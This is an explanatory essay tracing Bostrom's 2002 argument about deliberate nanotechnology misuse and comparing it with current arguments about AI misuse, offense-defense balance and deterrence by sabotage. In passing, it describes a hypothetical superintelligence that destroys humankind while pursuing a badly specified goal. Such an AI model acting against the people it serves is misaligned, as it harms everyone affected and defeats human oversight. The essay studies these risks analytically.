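# Bostrom's 2002 argument about nanotechnology misuse and its application to AI misuse

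## What Bostrom argued about nanotechnology in 2002

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way to build objects atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Yale University, put the deliberate misuse of this technology at the top of a list of sudden ways humanity could go extinct. Misuse means a person or group deliberately using a technology to cause harm, as opposed to an accident or an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursuing its own goals. Bostrom thought that a machine able to destroy the biosphere by copying itself would be easier to build than a defense against it, that access to the technology would be hard to control, and that an arms race between states that had it might lead to war. People who worry about AI misuse now make the same claims about AI, and how well the claims carry over depends partly on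 Bostrom's reasons for them.

The paper grew out of a talk at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized the idea of molecular manufacturing, had started the institute in the late 1980s to prepare society for the technology. In the announcement that became the Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, Bostrom asked readers for comments on the paper and wondered whether it might become an institute white paper. He published the paper in March 2002 in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Its first audience already took mature nanotechnology seriously, and Bostrom spent little space on whether anyone could build it.

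### Existential risks and the order of the bangs

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A possible disaster counts as a risk as long as people have some reason, given what they know at the time, to assign it a probability. The first atomic test counts because some physicists feared it might ignite the atmosphere, although this later turned out to be physically impossible. A reader can therefore doubt that destructive nanomachines will ever exist and still accept them as an existential risk.

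Bostrom sorted these risks into four categories. A bang is extinction in a relatively sudden disaster, whether accidental or deliberate. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into a society of technologically enhanced "posthuman" beings. In a shriek, such a society arises but achieves only a narrow range of what is possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman society arises but evolves until almost everything of value is gone.

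Bostrom listed eleven bangs, roughly in order of how likely he thought each was to cause extinction. Misuse of nanotechnology comes first and nuclear war second. Badly programmed superintelligence is fourth, a genetically engineered pathogen fifth, and accidental misuse of nanotechnology, the "gray goo" scenario, sixth. Asteroids and runaway global warming come last. He offered the order as a basis for discussion rather than a firm claim. He gave no probabilities for individual entries, but he thought the chance of existential disaster of any kind should not be set below 25%.

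Bostrom included a nanotechnology arms race in his first entry, on the misuse of nanotechnology, rather than listing it separately. That entry therefore covers two quite different scenarios: a malicious person releasing a weapon, and a war between states. Bostrom did not say how much each contributed to the entry's top ranking.

### The premises

The passage on nanotechnology misuse runs to three paragraphs. Written out as premises, it goes like this:

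1. Mature molecular nanotechnology will make it possible to build bacterium-sized replicators, machines that make copies of themselves from the materials around them. These could eat the biosphere, poison it, burn it or block out the sunlight.
2. One malicious person with the technology could cause human extinction by releasing them.
3. A destructive replicator is considerably easier to develop than an effective defense, which would have to be a worldwide immune system of nanomachines. Drexler's name for this was an "active shield".
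4. The work needs no rare isotopes and no large, recognizable plants, so the technology could be hard to regulate.
5. Even if defenses against limited attacks come first, states with nanotechnology may enter an arms race that ends in war.

If the weapon is easier to develop than the shield, it will probably arrive first. Bostrom called the time between the two a period of vulnerability. During this period, survival depends on keeping the technology out of the wrong hands, which is difficult because it doesn't require rare materials or big factories. Bostrom raised a separate danger from states for the more fortunate case, in which the shield arrives in time to stop a terrorist.

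Bostrom borrowed much of this argument. The idea of a replicator that devours the biosphere comes from Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), which described artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Bostrom cited that book, a later technical book by Drexler, and two other works, but added no engineering analysis. If the machines copy themselves, it follows fairly readily that a single person could do the damage, since the attacker has to make only the first few. Bostrom did not discuss in the passage what skills or equipment that would take.

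Bostrom supported the claim about regulation by contrasting nanotechnology with nuclear weapons, an argument he also credited to Drexler. His entry on pathogens gives the claim some further support. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones, and they soon published the work openly. Bostrom found it hard to see how anyone could contain information from open research in biotechnology, and he thought the same of nanotechnology. In a 2019 paper, he extended this concern to technologies in general.

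Bill Joy (2000) had made a similar case two years earlier in *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction had required scarce materials, protected information or large-scale activity. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require none of these, only knowledge, and he coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" to describe the danger. He also said that companies were developing these technologies for profit, whereas governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories. Joy thought destructive uses of nanotechnology were far easier to create than constructive ones. That is a weaker claim than Bostrom's, because a technology can be easier to abuse than to use well and still be easy to defend against.

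For the arms race, Bostrom relied on Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Arms race instability means that each rival has a dominant incentive to keep adding weapons, one that holds whatever the other side does. Crisis instability means that each has a dominant incentive to strike first. Under both conditions, two evenly matched powers would build up their arsenals until a crisis came, and then each would want to fire first. Bostrom himself added that foreseeing this may not prevent it, since people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union and it happened anyway.

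The most important premise is that attack is easier than defense, because the period of vulnerability depends on it. This is a claim about what analysts call the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to prevent or limit the damage. Bostrom asserted that the weapon "seems considerably easier" to develop than the defense, but gave no mechanism or estimate. Later in the paper, he treated the premise as an open question when he listed what one would need to know to put a probability on disaster, including how much harder it would be to design a foolproof global immune system than a replicator that can survive in the wild.

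### What Freitas calculated about defense

One of the works Bostrom cited does address that question, and it supports the opposite view. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to work out how fast replicators could consume the living world and whether anyone could stop them. He wrote it partly in response to Joy.

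The calculation first assumes that nothing hinders growth. A population of starting mass M₀ that copies itself every τ seconds grows as M(t) = M₀e^(t/τ), so it reaches mass M after τ × ln(M/M₀) seconds. Freitas took the smallest plausible replicator, with about 70 million atoms and a mass of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, and assumed it would multiply until it had turned all the carbon in the biosphere into about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of machines. The logarithm is then about 76, so with a copying time of 100 seconds, the replicators would use up the carbon in 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

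Real replicators would face limits. Wind would take weeks to carry them around the planet from a single release site, although an attacker who released them at a million sites could cut this to about 40 minutes. Heat would be a harder limit to avoid. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules. At that rate, replicators that kept global warming to about 4°C, roughly the level he thought climate monitoring would detect immediately, would take about 20 months to finish. Faster replicators would produce more warming and be detected sooner.

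Some scenarios leave less time to respond. In one, airborne replicators feed on carbon dioxide and sunlight until they darken the sky. Freitas calculated that complete blackout might follow the first measurable dimming by only three and a half hours, though better dust monitors could give earlier warning. He proposed launching non-replicating machines in 88-kilogram loads from a million sites, which would drag a fine net through the whole atmosphere in about a day.

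Freitas also considered a deliberate attack, in which replicators multiply in secret, then stop copying themselves and start destroying. During the secret phase, defenders have the advantage because they can stockpile machines in advance, their machines don't have to copy themselves or hide, and breaking a complicated device is easier than building one. Once the destruction starts, only the advantage of the stockpile remains in full. Catching an attack early would take enormous surveillance. Freitas estimated that inspecting every non-bacterial cell on Earth about once a year would require some 10²¹ monitoring robots.

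Freitas concluded that every scenario he examined appeared to allow early detection and an effective response. Bostrom cited the paper for the feasibility of replicators and the low ranking of accidents, but did not address its conclusion about defense. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Freitas assumed that defenders already have nanotechnology as good as the attacker's, with sensors running and stockpiles in place, while Bostrom was concerned with the years before anyone has these things. Still, the numbers are evidence against treating the attacker's advantage as fixed by physics. On Freitas's account, it depends largely on whether the defenders have prepared.

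### Why accidents ranked lower

Accidental "gray goo" was the more famous danger. Joy, quoting Drexler, had dwelt on the possibility that a simple laboratory accident could end life on Earth. Bostrom ranked such an accident five places below deliberate misuse because careful engineers can prevent it in several ways. They can avoid self-replication altogether, make the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, keep them in sealed environments, or design them so that nearly any mutation stops them working. Someone who wants a catastrophe will take none of these precautions. Freitas also argued that a machine able to digest all kinds of living matter would be so hard to design that it was highly unlikely to arise by chance.

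Bostrom thought accidental and intentional harm could be hard to separate. Nuclear technology could in principle be used only for peaceful purposes, but in practice states used it to build arsenals on hair-trigger alert, which can be launched by mistake. Military nanotechnology might carry similar risks. A state might even deliberately make its weapons somewhat unsafe to frighten an opponent.

Drexler's later work strengthened the case for ranking accidents low. The news report *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) described a paper in which he held that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. In the anniversary edition of his book, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), Drexler wrote that desktop-sized factories would be simpler and more efficient, and blamed the gray goo scare on a misreading of the original. If he is right, ordinary industry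 would have no dangerous replicators to lose control of. It is somewhat reassuring that a malicious builder would have to design one specially, but the efficiency of factories would not stop someone from trying.

### Two policies

Bostrom drew two recommendations from the argument. The more drastic was that states should keep preemptive force available as a last resort. He imagined a leading laboratory that has just built a general-purpose assembler, a device that can make a wide range of objects with atomic precision. Experts can foresee that replicators will be much easier to make than a reliable defense against them. Plans for replicators may already be on the internet, and other laboratories are close behind. Bostrom argued that the only option in that situation is to stop the assembler from spreading until defenses are in place.

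Bostrom proposed starting with regulation and thorough monitoring. States could allow assemblers only inside tamperproof sealed laboratories, for instance, as Drexler had suggested, rather than ban them. *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, from the Foresight Institute, explains that the walls could be thin because a centimeter of wall around a micron-sized device is like kilometers of wall around a person. States that refused to join would face persuasion, then pressure, then force, which would be no greater than necessary and might be followed by compensation for the population. Bostrom held that developing the technology without adequate regulation would count as an act of aggression. He rejected waiting for a demonstration of the danger, because the demonstration might destroy humanity. A state would therefore have to attack based on a forecast of the balance between offense and defense, which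 Bostrom listed among the unknowns.

Bostrom also recommended differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that defenses arrive first. He doubted that a ban on a commercially valuable technology could prevent every violation, and with self-replicating weapons a single violation could be fatal. But governments might still influence the order in which technologies appear. For nanotechnology, that meant deploying defenses before many independent powers had offensive capabilities. For biotechnology, it meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. This policy is reasonable even if the premises are quite doubtful, because early defenses are worth having whether or not attackers turn out to have a great advantage.

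### Where AI stood in the paper

The AI entry among the eleven bangs describes a mistake. Designers give a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than humans, a badly chosen goal, and the machine annihilates humankind while pursuing that goal. Bostrom's example was a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device. The list of bangs does not include people misusing AI.

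The scenario closest to AI misuse is a "shriek", in which humanity loses most of its potential but does not necessarily die out. A small group controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and uses it to form a world government, and the future then reflects that group's peculiar values. The danger here is that too few people control the technology, whereas in the nanotechnology argument it is that too many people get hold of it.

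Bostrom wanted superintelligence early. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that a superintelligence could advise on policy and speed up nanotechnology research, shortening the period of vulnerability. If the shield needs twenty more years of work than the weapon, making all the work go ten times faster shrinks the gap to two years. The benefit depends on defensive work speeding up as much as offensive work, and on people deploying the shield as quickly as they can design it. Getting nanotechnology first, by contrast, would do little to make superintelligence safer.

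Bostrom mentioned the possibility that greater intelligence would help attackers only in a note about intelligence-enhancing technologies in general. He conceded that these could make "evil persons" better at pursuing their ambitions, but wrote that on balance they still seemed well worth promoting. Writers on AI risk now use "uplift" for the corresponding effect of an AI system, meaning how much it raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other tools available.

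## The case for applying the argument to AI

Part of the case for applying Bostrom's argument to AI is older than the argument. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Bostrom's source for the arms race he describes, for a 1997 conference. Gubrud argued that military production fully automated by advanced AI would destabilize a confrontation between rough equals, just as molecular manufacturing would. Later writers on AI misuse reached similar conclusions, some by building on Bostrom or Joy and others without apparent influence from either.

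### Automated arms production

Gubrud started from cheap production by assemblers, which he supposed might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes. A country would let its assemblers multiply until they ran short of materials or energy, then use them to build factories that would make weapons. The whole buildup might take a day. Because growth is exponential, a rival's forces fall behind by roughly another factor of two with each copying cycle it loses. At fifteen minutes a cycle, a rival that starts an hour late is behind by sixteen to one. Gubrud thought that even a lead of a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack, so waiting would be dangerous for either side once it suspected that the other had begun.

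The advantage of striking first comes from crowding. As arsenals grow, opposing weapons end up close together in places that nobody owns, such as the oceans and near-Earth orbit, and attacks take less time. A side that attacks everywhere at once can do much of its damage before the victim can respond, since no warning travels faster than light. Gubrud also expected tiny sensors to make it impossible to hide missile submarines, which had reassured each side during the Cold War that it could retaliate after a first strike.

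Gubrud then argued that most of this would follow from AI alone. He thought people limit industrial production and military operations because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars. Machines able to replace human brains throughout industry and the armed forces would remove that limit. A fully automated production system can also, in principle, build another one, which makes it a slow replicator. He concluded that information technology might lead to "essentially the same dilemmas" even if assemblers proved unworkable.

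The argument is weakest on speed. Gubrud conceded that ordinary automated factories would probably copy themselves much more slowly than assemblers, but he did not estimate how slowly. How far a late starter falls behind depends on the length of the delay compared with the doubling time. If automated industry doubled once a year, a rival that started a month late would be only about 6% behind, which gives little reason to attack. The argument from AI alone therefore supports a long arms race better than a sudden one.

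Gubrud's worst case was AI and assemblers arriving together. He thought the world might cope better if assemblers came early, because countries would have time to get used to self-replicating production before AI sped everything up. Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come before nanotechnology.

Gubrud gave much less support to the fear of a lone attacker. He thought a self-replicating germ programmed to kill people with certain DNA was possible but had little military value, because it would endanger its makers, would probably be easy to defend against, and would be useless against an enemy whose war machine ran without people. Someone who only wants to kill need not care about military value. But Gubrud's claim that defense would probably be easy does conflict with Bostrom's premise that attack is easier, although Gubrud gave no argument for his claim.

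### Bostrom's own generalization

Bostrom himself provides the clearest documented link between the 2002 argument and later ones. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), cited his earlier paper and extended its ideas to technology in general. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he called the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

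- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

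Bostrom's definition of devastation includes events far less severe than extinction, such as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. He left open whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology puts mass destruction within reach of individuals or small groups. Bostrom imagined a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. Hundreds of people might each destroy a city without coordinating, although no single person could destroy civilization this way. An attack that does more damage can threaten civilization even if it is harder to carry out. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, civilization might well survive. If the same team could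 make a pathogen that kills billions, Bostrom thought civilization would probably last only a few years.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have incentives to do it. Bostrom imagined a Cold War in which each side could easily track the other's missile submarines, so whoever struck first would escape largely unharmed. The scenario closely resembles Gubrud's, although Bostrom did not cite him this time. Distinguishing the two types also separates the terrorist from the warring states, which Bostrom had put in one entry in 2002. Stopping the terrorist requires very effective policing, while stopping the states requires global governance.

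Bostrom's main Type-1 example is biotechnology. He listed AI under Type-2a as a possible source of a first-strike advantage, along with biological weapons, drone swarms and atomically precise manufacturing (another name for molecular nanotechnology). In a note, he added that a race to build superintelligence could force the leading developer to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. This danger from AI is not misuse, because nobody intends the harm.

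AI appears in the paper's discussion of threats from individuals mostly as part of the defense. Bostrom described a world in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around the neck and AI scans the recordings for signs of an attack. He calculated that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He did not say whether it would be desirable overall. Applying the lone-attacker argument to AI misuse therefore requires adding the claim that AI will make biotechnology or some other destructive technology much easier to use, which Bostrom did not claim in his examples.

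### How rare attackers add up

The Type-1 argument depends on large numbers. Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the part of the apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter. An illustration, with numbers that are not Bostrom's, shows how such rare people could matter. Suppose that 10 million people have access to a dangerous technology, that one in a million of them attempts an attack each year, and that this goes on for ten years. That makes 100 attempts. If a defense stops half of them, and a share s of attempts would otherwise work, the chance of at least one success is

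1 − (1 − s/2)¹⁰⁰.

If 1% of attempts would otherwise work, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 39%. If only 0.01% would, it is about 0.5%. The number of attackers is the same in both cases, so we can't infer much about the risk from the existence of dangerous people without some idea of how often they would succeed. Stopping 90% of attempts instead of half would cut the 39% to just under 10%.

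The illustration assumes that attempts are independent and occur at a steady rate, but one attack might inspire others, as Bostrom expected, or prompt governments to tighten controls. The illustration also assumes one attempt per million people every year, which is a stronger assumption than Bostrom's estimate of how many people have the motive.

Reducing the number of would-be attackers may help less than expected. In the illustration, halving the number lowers the probability from 39% to 22%. Bostrom thought that halving the apocalyptic residual would more plausibly cut Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a new technology will be. If a technology lets an average person kill a million people, he reasoned, it may be about as likely to let that person kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation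 only in the narrow range of cases where the full number would be enough to cause it but half would not.

### AI as a source of skill

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that AI could give malicious but otherwise average people the skills of an expert. This claim is central to his essay but missing from Bostrom's 2019 paper. Amodei quoted Joy at length and took the title of his section on misuse, "A surprising and terrible empowerment", from Joy's essay, which came out two years before Bostrom's 2002 paper. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended Amodei's essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

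Amodei argued that mass destruction takes both ability and motive, and that the two rarely go together. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. Rare exceptions include Bruce Ivins, the biodefense researcher who seems to have carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. Amodei feared that an AI system could guide an unskilled person through making and releasing a biological weapon over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer, and could supply practical know-how that is hard to find in writing. In the illustration above, such help would raise both the number of people with access and the share of attempts that work.

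Amodei wrote that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested its models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The importance of such an increase depends on the starting probability. Tripling the success rate in the illustration raises the 39% chance to about 78%, but the 0.5% chance to only 1.5%.

In the 2002 argument, nanotechnology was itself the weapon, whereas in Amodei's account the weapon is a pathogen that an attacker makes with advice from AI. The attacker still needs biological materials, so society can also intervene there. For example, companies that make DNA to order could check orders for dangerous sequences. Amodei noted that no federal rule in the United States required this, and cited a study in which 36 of 38 providers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He supported mandatory screening in addition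 to safeguards on AI models.

Biology may also offer something close to Bostrom's replicator. "Mirror life" would be organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use. Amodei explained that existing enzymes might be unable to break them down, so they could spread uncontrollably and, in the worst case, destroy all life on Earth. Scientists who warned about this in 2024 thought that mirror bacteria could plausibly be created within one to a few decades. Amodei suggested that an AI far more capable than those of early 2026 might make this possible sooner. The feasibility and effects of mirror life are very uncertain, but the scenario does not require molecular nanotechnology.

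Amodei thought the best objection was that people who could carry out such an attack might not want to. A pathogen may infect the attacker and is hard to aim at particular victims, and most disturbed people may lack the patience for months of work. He thought an attack was unlikely to come as soon as it became widely possible. But he considered lack of motive flimsy protection because some terrorists are patient, and he saw a serious risk of a major attack once the chances added up across millions of people and several years. Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability follows the same reasoning, and in Amodei's case AI supplies the ability to attack.

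### Keeping the capability away from attackers

If AI can supply dangerous skills, the obvious response is to control who gets them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the AI laboratory Google DeepMind plans to do this. The paper defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. The plan is to test models for dangerous capabilities, train them to refuse harmful requests, monitor their use, limit sensitive capabilities to approved users, and protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) from theft. It also proposes using AI to strengthen society's defenses, for instance by quickly fixing flaws in the software that runs critical infrastructure.

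Shah and colleagues hold that developers must prepare for severe harm before there is clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause it, much as Bostrom refused in 2002 to wait for a demonstration. They also expect honest mistakes to be significantly less likely than misuse to cause severe harm, because ordinary safety engineering can prevent mistakes. Bostrom ranked nanotechnology accidents below attacks for a similar reason. But their definition of misuse is narrower than his. It excludes a state that builds its own AI to attack a rival, because that state is not acting against the developer's intent. Their plan also does not cover harms arising from the interaction of several actors.

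Restricting access gets harder as AI gets cheaper to build. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Chip performance per dollar was doubling about every two years, and better algorithms were halving the computation needed for this task every nine months. Together, those rates halve the cost about every six and a half months. If the cost of training language models fell at the same rate, a $100 million model would cost about $100,000 five and a half years later. Theft or public release of a model's weights would spread its capabilities immediately.

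The same improvements let the biggest spenders build still better models. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect large developers to encounter most dangerous capabilities first, which gives them and governments some time to prepare before others catch up. A developer might use its stronger model to find and fix software flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this would work in fields that strongly favor the attacker, and give biotechnology as an example. There they cite Bostrom's 2019 paper for the possibility that future technologies could cause large-scale harm. This citation completes the documented connection between the 2002 paper and work on AI, but it supports a general warning, not the claim that attack is easier than defense.

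### Offense, defense and sabotage

The most direct statement of that claim for AI is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They wrote that "AI Is Often Offense Dominant" and, unlike Bostrom in 2002, gave reasons. Pathogens copy themselves and do damage while researchers are still working on a cure. Power grids and water systems often run old software that operators cannot easily update, because the systems must stay on or the software's maker has gone out of business. Defenders have to deal with every flaw because an attacker needs only one. Hendrycks and his co-authors accepted that frequently updated software, such as a web browser, is much less exposed. Their claim is therefore about particular targets, and critics dispute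 how far such judgments hold as technology changes.

They concluded from this that a technology should spread widely if it favors defense but not if it favors catastrophic attacks. They thought governments could enforce this rule by tracking advanced AI chips as they track enriched uranium, since few companies can make the chips and most of the chips are in large data centers. This differs from the 2002 argument, which held that nanotechnology would be hard to regulate because it requires no rare materials or recognizable factories.

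Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that rival states deter each other by threatening sabotage, an arrangement they named "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". A state that tries to dominate the others with AI should expect them to disable its project. They might begin by spying on it, then secretly corrupt its training, then openly attack its computers, and as a last resort bomb its data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that the major powers are already roughly in this situation, because large AI projects are easy to damage. Putting a data center underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and would still leave it vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

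The proposal resembles Bostrom's case for preemptive force, since both would allow an attack on a laboratory before anyone had used its technology as a weapon. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists nothing by Bostrom in its bibliography, however, so any borrowing is undocumented. It and Bostrom's 2019 paper both describe how the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but that story is too well known to show influence.

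The two policies also have different aims. Bostrom wanted to stop a dangerous technology from spreading until defenses were ready, and in 2019 he allowed that a single dominant superpower could in theory provide the necessary control. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to prevent any one state from becoming that dominant. They rejected proposals for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence first because they thought China would see it coming and respond. They proposed limiting what terrorists could obtain rather than trying to deter them, which fits Bostrom's view that threats do not work on the apocalyptic residual.

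Sabotage might not keep the peace. Gubrud feared that rivals would strike early because waiting would leave them weaker, and deterrence by sabotage relies on that same incentive. Such deterrence can stabilize relations only if a state whose data centers are attacked accepts the loss and does not retaliate more widely. Hendrycks and colleagues recognized the danger of escalation. They recommended that states make clear in advance how they would respond at each stage, build large data centers far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial one.

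## The case that AI differs too much from nanotechnology

Bostrom's 2002 argument concerned a machine nobody has built, while AI is already in wide use. This is the most obvious reason to doubt that the argument is a good guide to AI misuse. Other reasons concern how the two technologies do damage, how the balance between attack and defense changes, what nanotechnology policy actually addressed, and what the word "misuse" does not cover.

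### Nanotechnology never arrived

Nobody has built a replicator or a shield against one, so nobody knows whether Bostrom was right that the replicator is easier to build. People who argue that AI is also easier to misuse than to defend against therefore can't cite nanotechnology as a case where this proved true.

Scientists have not even agreed that the machines are possible. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, found no consensus when it reviewed the question in 2015. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences had identified no specific errors in Drexler's calculations, but thought that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing would become. Britain's Royal Society was dismissive, reporting no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature. However, it gave the subject only two pages and may have been considering Drexler's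 early idea of tiny mobile assemblers rather than the factories he later defended. The Nobel laureate Richard Smalley had also debated Drexler in print, but none of the people Open Philanthropy interviewed suggested that the debate had settled anything.

The five people Open Philanthropy interviewed, including Drexler, generally found some form of the technology plausible. The physicist Philip Moriarty thought it would work only with a limited range of materials, and Richard Jones, also a physicist, doubted that engineers could get from soft machines made of biological molecules to the hard ones Drexler described. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, thought a dangerous version might be possible within a decade if it got substantial investment and researchers agreed on how to build it. More than a decade later, nobody has built the machines or made a large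 effort to build them, so the forecast is still untested.

Even these two believers no longer considered runaway replicators the main danger. They thought such replicators were physically possible but expected other dangers from nanotechnology to be more likely and to come sooner. Open Philanthropy was more concerned about factories that could build more factories and then make centrifuges for enriching uranium or cheap weapons such as drones. This scenario still includes Bostrom's arms race and small group of attackers, but not a weapon that could destroy the biosphere by itself.

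Estimates of the risk shifted too. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the best guesses of people at a conference in Oxford about disasters before 2100. Both men worked at the university's Future of Humanity Institute. These were some of the median answers:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
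| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

In Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, nanotechnology weapons tied with AI as the most likely cause of extinction, and participants thought these weapons were ten times as likely to cause it as a nanotechnology accident. Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a grain of salt", partly because they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) still named molecular nanotechnology alongside biotechnology and machine intelligence as a source of significant risk.

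In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at the same institute, estimated that AI pursuing goals of its own had a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. He gave no separate figure for nanotechnology, but included it in a combined 1 in 50 chance with dystopias, aliens, microbes brought back from other planets and radical scientific experiments. Ord's numbers are one person's judgment and cover more than extinction, so they are not strictly comparable with the survey's. Still, the estimated risk from nanotechnology had gone from equal to that from AI to at most a fifth of it. This is more likely to be because AI advanced quickly while molecular manufacturing did not, since no experiment in those years showed that defending against replicators was easier than Bostrom had thought.

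The best reply to the comparison with nanotechnology is that AI exists, so researchers can measure how much a model helps an attacker or a defender, whereas Bostrom could only guess about replicators. This makes the worry about AI easier to test and the comparison less useful, because measuring AI directly gives better evidence than an analogy does.

Drexler also replies that AI may revive progress toward nanotechnology. In 1981 he proposed designing proteins as the first step toward molecular machinery, but protein design turned out to be extremely difficult. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he argues that AI systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, have removed this obstacle. He concedes that the chain of further developments "remains long", with several more generations of materials and devices needed, and says readers can largely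 set the prospect aside for now. If he is right, nanotechnology is worth watching again, but faster progress toward it is not evidence that attackers would have the advantage when it arrived.

### A replicator needs no help

A replicator would do all its damage unaided, whereas an attacker advised by AI still has to obtain materials, carry out the plan and avoid getting caught. This limits the number of people AI can make dangerous. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, described a "Goldilocks zone" of people whom published research helps most because they are skilled enough to use a discovery but not skilled enough to make it themselves. Experts likewise don't need advice from an AI system, and some novices can't act on it. However, Shevlane and Dafoe noted that ready-made code helps less capable attackers more than a scientific paper does,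 and an AI system that carries out steps instead of explaining them would extend the zone to less skilled people.

The reply is that a pathogen is also a replicator, and once released it spreads without help from the AI or the attacker. Defense may also be difficult. Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and that HIV still had no vaccine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage.

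AI and biology together therefore recreate most of the 2002 argument, but with a less destructive weapon. A virus needs hosts, and people can avoid one another, whereas Bostrom's replicator could feed on the whole biosphere. Participants in the 2008 survey seem to have agreed. They thought an engineered pandemic was slightly more likely than nanotechnology weapons to kill a million people and equally likely to kill a billion, but less than half as likely to cause extinction. Mirror bacteria, if they can be made, might come closer to Bostrom's replicator.

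Software can replicate too. Shevlane and Dafoe gave the example of the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student meant to be harmless but that spread much more aggressively than he expected. However, a worm can't consume physical matter, and the harm it does depends on what the infected computers control.

### The balance between attack and defense can change

Bostrom treated the attacker's advantage as a property of the technology. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe showed in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that it can also depend on how much both sides spend. One of their models covers attackers looking for "zero days", software flaws that the defender has not yet found.

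Suppose a program has N flaws and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. Attackers put in effort A and the defender puts in effort D, with neither exceeding N. The two sides search independently, and nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. The defender misses a share 1 − D/N of the flaws, so the attackers can expect to end up with

S = A × (1 − D/N)

zero days. If the program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attackers get 9 that the defender missed. If each side finds 50, they get 25. If each finds 90, they are back to 9, and if each finds all 100, they get none. At low levels of effort, the two sides rarely find the same flaw, so extra searching by both mostly helps the attackers. At high levels, the defender has found nearly everything.

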